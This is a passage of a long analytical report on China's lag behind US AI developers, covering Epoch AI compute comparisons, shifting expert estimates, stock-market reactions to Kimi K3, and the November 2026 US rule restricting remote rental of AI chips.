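| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI thinks xAI's models are probably inefficient for their size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and about seven times as much as V4 Pro's pre-training. Compute alone therefore doesn't explain the lags in the first table.

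Epoch AI considered three ways that companies with less compute could keep up, and whether each helped them more than it helped their richer rivals. One was to invent better methods, but AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so a shortage slows this work too. Junior researchers also earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which makes it harder for DeepSeek to keep the best people.

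Chinese companies could copy methods that others have shown to work. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But US companies can copy Chinese methods just as easily. Copying also hasn't eliminated research costs, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

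Training on the outputs of stronger models is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for a several-fold difference in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

Copying also takes time. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a company that fully understood a new US model on the day of its release would need about three months to train its own, and US companies would have moved on by then. R1 and Qwen3 lagged by four months, which suggests that a Chinese company that mainly follows can't do much better than R1, however efficient it becomes. To get closer, it would have to find the next important method first or start training before the US model came out.

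Epoch AI's best explanation for the steady lag is that the overall compute gap has not changed much, but it calls this a weak guess. It has no good data on total budgets, and the gap in compute used for individual training runs has grown somewhat. US companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and they can use their best models to speed up their research. If the lag stays at seven months while the difference in spending grows several-fold, the claim that compute decides who leads will be much harder to defend.

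## Whether experts and forecasters changed their estimates

Most independent tests put China's lag at four to nine months both before and after R1, but prominent people's estimates changed a lot. Some had dropped their old figures before DeepSeek released R1, while others cut theirs afterwards and later raised them again.

### The same people before and after R1

Eric Schmidt seems to be the clearest example of an expert who changed his view. Telecom Live's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race* contrasted his 2024 claim that the United States led by two or three years with his Washington Post opinion piece after R1, which called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point".

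Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt had changed his mind about China's lag in AI two months before R1. On 18 November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). He said that limiting China's hardware had "worked for a while", but that Chinese companies seemed to have found enough chips anyway. In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and "I'm now wrong". The models that changed his mind were Alibaba's Qwen and one that the transcript calls "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan.

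Schmidt's new view was no better supported than his old one. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model matched o1-preview until R1, so the United States was still ahead when he spoke at Harvard. He also said that Chinese firms had matched American hardware with their own chips, but DeepSeek's researchers later put Huawei's main 2025 chip at about 60% of an H100's performance. After R1, CGTN's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek 'turning point' for AI race* (2025), from China's state broadcaster, reported that he wanted more American open-source work, more investment in projects such as Stargate, and for leading labs to share their training methods.

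Kai-Fu Lee changed his estimate of China's lag behind the US after R1. In March 2025 he told Reuters that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything", but now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, such as infrastructure software (Free Malaysia Today, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, 2025). By November 2026 his estimate was six to 12 months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reported this figure as a sign that Chinese models were "quickly catching up", but it is at least twice the three months Lee gave in March 2025.

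The two figures measure slightly different things. Lee's 2025 figure was about techniques, and his 2026 figure was about how far Chinese open-weight models trailed those of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His business interests also influenced the first estimate. His company, 01.AI, had just decided to help businesses use AI models instead of competing to build the best one, so it benefited from strong, free Chinese models.

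Lee's view of export controls shifted too. In 2025 he called them a "double edged sword" that hurt Chinese firms in the short term but forced them to innovate. In 2026 he still thought the controls had shaped Chinese companies' strategy, but he called it an American misconception that they were the main reason those companies built models with less compute. He thought the companies were frugal because they cared more about profit than about winning a race. If he is right, the argument that Washington accidentally made DeepSeek efficient is much weaker.

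Dario Amodei claimed that his views had changed very little. Soon after his January 2025 essay, he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable AI developer for more than a year. He said that three to five US companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He called this a milestone but thought people were "way overreacting" to the cost. He also said that he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and was only now saying so publicly. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what he expected in 2024, but his account is consistent with his argument that V3's cost was on trend.

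CNews's *Китай отстает от США в ИИ на пару месяцев* (2026), a Russian summary of CNBC's reporting, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. He thought they were closer than people had believed one or two years earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the United States was far ahead in chips but that China was not behind in AI models. This view supported his case against the controls, which Nvidia had opposed since before R1.

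Hassabis doubted that China could go beyond catching up. He said inventing something was about 100 times harder than copying it, and that no Chinese developer had yet produced an advance comparable to the transformer, the 2017 Google design behind today's language models. Lee also conceded in 2026 that the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs, and in July 2024 Liang Wenfeng had described the real gap as one between original work and imitation. The critics CNews mentions reply that DeepSeek's efficiency was itself an innovation. Hassabis has a reason to play down Chinese developers because he competes with them, but Lee and Liang have no such reason.

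Chinese executives were often more pessimistic than American commentators. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) warned that the gap with the US might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives there blamed a shortage of computing power and said US infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger. Tang's caution deserves some weight because Zhipu had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gave him good reason to sound confident.

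Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised tighter controls in January 2025 but was defending sales of the H20 by July. He treated the United States as the leader throughout.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | US two or three years ahead (May 2024) | US falling behind (November 2024) | Estimate, before R1 |
| Kai-Fu Lee | China six to nine months behind (before R1, as he recalled it) | Three months in core technologies (March 2025); six to 12 months (November 2026) | Estimate, down and then up |
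| Demis Hassabis | China further behind than a few months (2024–25, as he recalled it) | Perhaps a few months (January 2026) | Estimate |
| Tang Jie | Gap may be widening (January 2026) | China will soon match the best US model (June 2026) | Outlook, long after R1 |
| Howard Lutnick | Tighten controls (January 2025) | Sell the H20 (July 2025) | Policy |
| Dario Amodei | DeepSeek is China's best lab; keep the US ahead (before R1, as he recalled it) | The same, with tighter controls (early 2025) | Neither |
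| Jensen Huang | Controls are a mistake (Nvidia's position before R1) | Controls have failed (May 2025); China is not behind on models (November 2025) | Not his policy |

Three of the earlier views in the table were recalled after R1, when people knew what had happened. Lee and Hassabis may have overstated or understated their old estimates. Schmidt's change is the best documented, because reporters recorded both statements when he made them, but R1 cannot have caused it.

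The estimates also tended to shift with the latest model release. Lee gave his three-month figure two months after R1, when no stronger Chinese or American reasoning model had yet drawn attention away from it. Tang spoke of a widening gap two months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had increased the US lead on Epoch AI's index to nearly nine points. He was confident again in June, when Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 was doing well.

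### Published gap figures and dated forecasts

Changes in estimates are easier to track for organisations that publish regular figures than for individuals. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, concluded that the performance gap between the US and China had "effectively closed" and that they had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

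The conclusion rests on votes at Chatbot Arena. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc gần như ‘xóa sổ’ lợi thế AI của Mỹ*, a Vietnamese summary of a Fortune article. Under the Arena scoring formula, that gap means voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least about 85% of the time. In February 2025 R1 briefly matched the best US model. By March 2026 the leading US model was 39 points ahead, enough to win about 56% of votes. On Stanford's figures, nearly all the narrowing had happened by February 2025, and the gap was slightly wider a year later.

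Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found the opposite pattern. It put the gap between US and Chinese AI at an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, which *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called the lowest on record. A percentage gap is little help in estimating how many months behind China is, but repeating the same measure can still show whether the gap is narrowing. It narrowed in mid-2026, a year and a half after R1, and Bloomberg Intelligence credited Zhipu and Moonshot rather than DeepSeek.

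Journalists repeated such findings widely, which can make a single finding look like several pieces of evidence. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China appeared to be erasing the US lead that year, and cited Stanford. They also quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

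Forecasts with a date and a clear outcome are more useful because events can prove them wrong. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January 2026 conference that there was less than a 20% chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time, though he saw its lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Lin was talking about overtaking and Yao about catching up. If Chinese companies stayed several months behind, they would have done neither.

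In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced US model, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. The first three months of 2027 were seven to nine months away, so Musk was predicting roughly the lag that Epoch AI had measured since 2023. Only Tang was forecasting a narrower gap. A month later Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only about a third of the benchmarks that Moonshot had chosen, which did not show that Tang was right.

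### How AI 2027 placed China

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, possibly into superintelligence. In it, an invented US company called OpenBrain leads its main rivals by three to nine months. The leading Chinese company is called DeepCent, a name that recalls DeepSeek. R1 evidently influenced the forecasters' choice of leading Chinese company, but they didn't put that company level with the Americans.

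In the summary of *AI 2027*, China realises in 2026 that it is falling behind, largely because it lacks computing power. The government then sends all new chips, whether made in China or smuggled from Taiwan, to one enormous site, the Centralized Development Zone. The zone ends up with millions of chips and 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as one top US company.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why a fivefold US advantage in compute produces a lead of only three to six months. A model's quality depends on how much compute goes into one project, and American companies split the country's compute among them. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China as a whole had 15%. A national project that pooled two-thirds of that would have ten times DeepSeek's share and match or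 exceed OpenAI's.

The scenario's predicted lag has been more accurate than its explanation of how China would keep up. Most measurements in 2026 fell between four and nine months, and Tang's January warning about compute closely resembles the opening of the story's second year. But by late 2026 China's best models came from Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which competed with one another for scarce chips. Beijing was also turning away H200s rather than collecting every chip it could get. The American advantage in compute may have been larger than the group assumed, since Bernstein estimated that the United States had about seven times China's compute in 2025. Chinese companies therefore stayed within the predicted range without pooling their chips and possibly with less compute. Distillation, rented chips abroad and better methods could all have made up part of the difference,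 while *Why America Wins* gives most of the credit to concentrating chips.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which examined news sites, forums, videos and blogs from 4 to 7 April 2025, found that many accounts left out DeepCent and the race between the United States and China.

### R1 as a "punctuation event"

Some academic writers have treated R1 as a turning point in the history of AI, most explicitly Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They borrow a theory from evolutionary biology in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. They call R1's release a "punctuation event" and say it overturned, within a single news cycle, the belief that leading AI needed huge amounts of US-controlled computing power.

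Two of their premises are weak for reasons unrelated to evolution. They write that R1 matched o1 for less than $6 million, but that figure covers only V3's final training run. They also treat R1 as proof that export controls failed and forced Chinese companies to become efficient, although DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. As evidence of this efficiency, they cite a RAND estimate that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much to run as comparable US ones. The estimate doesn't show that a chip shortage caused the difference. It is also hard to generalise, because CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a similar US model on some tests and more expensive on others.

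They do offer a mathematical test for a punctuation event. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of all AI use that goes to one system in one setting. H is zero when a single system has all the use, and it rises as use spreads more evenly. A punctuation event happens when H rises faster than some critical rate. Baciak and colleagues claim that R1 made H rise far faster than that, but they give no value for the critical rate or for H and leave the measurement to future work.

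OpenRouter's records allow a rough check. Taboga estimates that the four leading US companies' closed models had 64% of use there when R1 came out, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. With all use divided into those models and everything else, the entropy H hardly changed in the year after R1, going from 0.65 to 0.66, and was 0.54 in July 2026.

This check could miss a jump in H that reversed during 2025, though a brief jump would not be the lasting reorganisation that the theory describes. "Everything else" also covers many models, and a full count might show that use had spread among them.

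The third figure shows a flaw in the test. The largest shift in the records came in the first half of 2026, yet H fell, because the newcomers ended up with a larger majority than the Americans had held. Entropy measures how evenly use is spread, not who has it. If two rivals with 64% and 36% of the market swapped places, H would not change, and the test would miss the upheaval.

The paper also dates the main changes to before R1. It starts the current epoch with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. Its best statistical evidence of an abrupt change is Epoch AI's finding that the best models, which American companies built, began to improve nearly twice as fast around April 2024, nine months before R1.

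### Kimi K3 and the stock market

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the best US ones. US share indexes then fell by almost the same amount as in January 2025, but investors sold different companies.

| | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| A leading US rival's price | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Period measured | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
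| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 was cheap enough to make investors doubt how many chips AI would need. Kimi K3 cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so the saving on a whole set of tests was only 29%. It was also the slowest of the six models he compared. Moonshot had not made AI much cheaper, but it had become another supplier of nearly the best models, which was bad news mainly for other companies that sold little except models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which have large businesses besides AI, lost little or gained.

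The comparison is biased towards this explanation because Zhipu and MiniMax first sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had no public share price that could fall after R1. DeepSeek's very low prices may have alarmed investors in Chinese AI start-ups just as much in 2025. The July figures also cover two trading days instead of one. During those days the conflict between the United States and Iran flared up again, and investors were already marking down chip companies. Taboga does not claim that Kimi K3 caused the falls.

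Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all, as DeepSeek had done after releasing R1. This supports the argument that a chip shortage hurts Chinese companies most when they try to offer a model widely.

In Washington the model's test results mattered more than its price. On 22 July Chow wrote that some experts had put the US lead at three years or more in 2022, and that R1 had cut it to months. To many people's surprise, he wrote, it now seemed to be down to weeks. The three-year estimate was probably too high, since the longest lag Epoch AI has recorded is 14 months. The estimate of weeks rested on results less than a week old, some of them from Alibaba, which owns Chow's newspaper. Kimi K3's weak results in hacking tests also suggested a much longer lag in at least one field.

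### The "DeepSeek moment"

The phrase "DeepSeek moment" is modelled on "ChatGPT moment", by which Lee meant the arrival of a model good enough to bring AI into ordinary life and business. In May 2024, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reported his complaint that Americans had had theirs 17 months earlier. At a Beijing forum in late March 2025, he said that China's had come and called it the "DeepSeek moment", according to Liang and Li of the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. He may not have been the first to use the phrase.

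Other writers soon used the phrase more broadly. VietNamNet used it for the event that set off a rush of investment in Chinese AI start-ups, with share listings in Hong Kong at a five-year high. Baciak and colleagues capitalized it and argued that, because DeepSeek had released R1 just before the Lunar New Year, Chinese companies now saved their best models for that season. In February 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all released major models within weeks of one another. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also released new models in that period, and they had no reason to follow the Chinese holidays. By then, companies in both countries were releasing models so often that almost any six-week period would include several releases.

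The phrase also combines three things that happened at once in January 2025: a Chinese model came close to the best US one, it was very cheap, and the public and the markets noticed. These don't always happen together. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had caught up about as fast in September 2024 but drew little attention. Kimi K3 came close and frightened investors, but it wasn't especially cheap. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, was more like R1. It was about five points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, roughly a seventh of GPT-5.6 Sol's price.

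## The US restrictions of October and November 2026

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek's products from the computers of federal civilian agencies. The order does not restrict the company's chips or research. In November BIS restricted the rental of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, a practice Chinese developers had come to rely on. BIS did not mention DeepSeek when it announced the rule, but the rule could do the company far more harm than the October order.

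### DeepSeek on government computers

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, signed an order on 24 July 2026 requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. DHS made it public on 19 October, but it had applied to agencies since late July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It does not apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

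Mullin used a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky technology from its purchases, so he did not have to wait for Congress to pass the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. If that period ran from Mullin's signature, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the government's software suppliers could read the order.

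IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) summarises DHS's reasons. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems. It collects personal information when people create accounts, and it may track them. Anything an official types into the app could reach China and become useful intelligence, alone or combined with public data. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, and it cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

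Nearly all of this concerns DeepSeek's app and online service, not the copies of its models that contractors run on American servers. The case for banning those contractors' products therefore depends on the warning about the models themselves. Flaws in an iPhone app do not support that warning.

China's commerce ministry replied on 20 October, telling Washington to "immediately correct wrong practices" and promising "all necessary measures" without naming any, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The ministry said the order ignored understandings between Trump and Xi, and asked the United States to use the two countries' new AI dialogue instead. In a separate statement, it objected to US sanctions on five Chinese entities, including an AI firm founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A US jury had convicted Ding in January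 of stealing AI trade secrets, and a court partly overturned the conviction in August.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The week before, Beijing had proposed its own limits on exporting certain advanced AI models.

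The state newspaper Global Times was blunter than the ministries. Its editorial *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) complained that every charge relied on words such as "may" and "might". That is fair on data transfers, since DHS described what could happen and cited no case in which an official's data had reached the Chinese government, but it is less fair on security, where DHS also relied on forensic analyses of DeepSeek's products. The editorial added that three months of the ban had not slowed DeepSeek down. There was no reason to expect it to, because the order controls what American civil servants use and buy.

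### Renting chips outside China

The November rule deals with a gap in the October 2023 controls, which did not expressly cover remote access. As a result, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

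The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times. If that is right, Chinese companies get more than 40% of their AI computing power from sources that Washington now wants to cut off. The figure for rented chips is probably more reliable, since large data centres are hard to hide and smugglers try to leave no records.

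### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments, due by 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise it afterwards. The official text calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" chips because Trump had ordered the government to change the term.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

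Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre refuses to explain, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the US law firm Holland & Knight, points out that indirect use also counts, so a data centre can cross the limit by renting chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

The obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse them.

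BIS exempted one kind of work, recommendation systems that only rank or suggest products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so it does not cover training a language model.

Under a separate provision, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports monthly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the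 controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and pay foreign factories to make them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless the factory can show otherwise. The National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS has removed two of the ways a factory can do so when the designer is Chinese or comes from one of the five countries. That should make it harder for another company to get chips from TSMC through shell companies, as Huawei did.

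BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after telling staff not to enforce it. This removed the country tiers and the control on exporting the weights of closed models, but the worldwide rule that lets BIS control foreign-made chips containing US technology remains.

### How low the limit is

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The H200 has the same TPP and gives the same answer. TechCrunch rounded it to 750, according to The Vanguard USA.

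The H800 that DeepSeek used for V3 has a TPP of about 15,800. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 therefore comes to:

2,048 × 15,800 ≈ 32.4 million TPP

That is 2.7 times the limit. Some estimates of V3's training assumed a slower H800, equivalent to a TPP of 11,200, which would still put the cluster at 1.9 times the limit. The comparison shows how little computing power a foreign data centre can now offer Chinese customers without a licence. A rule about renting would not have stopped DeepSeek from training V3, because it used its own chips.

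A customer who stayed under the limit could still train models, but slowly. The table assumes 758 chips working as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s did when training V3.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2.788 million | 5 months |
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash together | About 10 million | 18 months |

DeepSeek trained V3 in 57 days. A company could therefore train another model like V3 in a single data centre without a licence, but a model of V4's size would be badly out of date before its training finished.

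WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The Trump administration abandoned that rule as too burdensome but has now set a lower limit for data centres with Chinese customers.

### Megaspeed and the timing

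Officials had been considering a rule on remote access since 2023, and the House had twice passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that issuing the rule could help the department answer its critics.

Much of the criticism in November concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company and Nvidia customer. US officials were investigating whether it had supplied American AI computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. The reported order of events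 does not establish that Nvidia's lawyer caused the pause, but it was damaging for the department responsible for enforcing the controls. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually say that other departments wrote its rule, and WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue one. Bessent had defended sales of the H20 in August 2025 as a way to hold back Huawei. Selling China a weak chip while stopping it from renting strong ones is consistent, but stricter than the administration's earlier position.

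Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted predictions that the new Congress would examine the administration's chip policy closely. Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and in 2025 he had loosened controls when he wanted something from Beijing. This time he did not delay the rule until after the meeting, seemingly because pressure in Washington mattered more.

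No DeepSeek release visibly influenced the rule. The rule took the form it did because officials had long known about the gap and the reports on Megaspeed made it embarrassing to leave it open.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. For years it had advised companies that selling computing power did not count as exporting any of these, since the provider sends the customer no hardware or software. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over rented computing, but Congress has not passed the act. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

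The doubt is weakest for new shipments, because BIS has long been able to require a licence based on how the buyer will use a chip, and the rule adds one more restricted use. The requirement is much harder to defend for chips that are already installed. When a data centre in Malaysia takes on a Chinese customer, the chips stay in place and the same company owns them, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs its permission.

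BIS also wrote that the October 2023 controls had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised anyone who had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and writers in the National Law Review mocked the idea of a rule that had supposedly existed for years without anyone seeing it.

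BIS's position has some merit. If a Chinese company arranges for a data centre to buy thousands of chips and then uses nearly all of them, that looks much like buying the chips through an intermediary. But companies could reasonably have relied on BIS's own advice, and BIS would have had less need for a new act if the old rule had been so clear.

The courts may never settle the question, because a data centre that depends on BIS for its future supply of Nvidia chips has a good reason to comply even if it thinks it would win in court.

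### First effects on Chinese companies

Chinese executives began to talk about shortages within weeks. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would be late. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and that it would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Lau's statement is better evidence of an immediate effect, because a company gains little by telling investors its products will be delayed, whereas Wu was forecasting two years ahead and also promoting Alibaba's chips.

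Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other sources of income and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu lose money and have to keep training and releasing new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial research firm Morningstar told The Economist that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". A Shanghai investor worried that engineers would leave for other jobs or other countries if they had no chips to work with.

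Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, published a post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which circulated widely before it was taken down. He told AFP that the new rule and the American companies' defences against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times, but he described developers as worried, not depressed. Companies that build applications on existing models have hardly noticed. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said that few of them train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most powerful chips.

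These are all early predictions. No Chinese company has yet released a model planned entirely under the new rule, and some of the shortage began before it. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers in July, four months earlier.

### Ways round the rule

The limit applies to each data centre, and BIS counts "linked" centres as one, so a company cannot get around it by splitting a large training run between two connected buildings. It could still rent up to 757 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. To reach 10,000 chips it would need 14 sites, provided that none of them had other Chinese customers using up the allowance. Training a large model this way would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for experiments, which can run separately and which use most of an AI company's computing power. The rule may therefore hinder large training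 runs more than the research that makes them efficient.

Chinese companies could also move to other countries. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy in China, expects that middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The 12-million limit applies in both. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Kazakhstan, whatever the chips' purpose. Japan faces no such blanket requirement, so officials would have to find out who the final customer of a Japanese data centre was. The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because it regulates exports.

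The simplest remedy for the shortage is for Beijing to let more H200s into the mainland from Hong Kong, where about 600,000 were waiting in November. Together, those chips have roughly 800 times the computing power that one foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Releasing them would ease the shortage quickly but somewhat weaken the campaign for Chinese chips.

Enforcement depends heavily on private companies. Exporters must investigate data centres, and data centres must investigate their customers' owners, including those who try to hide. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should make smuggling harder. But tracking does not show who is using a chip remotely, so it will do little to catch data centres that lie about their customers. BIS also lost many employees in 2025, and the reported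 pause in the Megaspeed inquiry suggests that enforcement faced other obstacles besides staffing.

### The compute gap up to 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how the compute gap might develop under two policies. Under the more commercial policy, Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips but directs the business through large US cloud providers. Under the stricter policy, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200. The table gives the ratio of the computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

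| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud providers | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Without strict enforcement the 2027 gap in the second row would be 6 times, so Rhodium expects enforcement to double it. The Institute for Progress's estimate gives a similar result. If Chinese companies lost all their rented and smuggled chips, they would keep about 55% of their computing power, and a gap of 6 would become:

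6 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 11

Withdrawing the H200 licences could account for the rest. But smuggled chips that have already reached China will keep running, so the full effect may come later than Rhodium's date.

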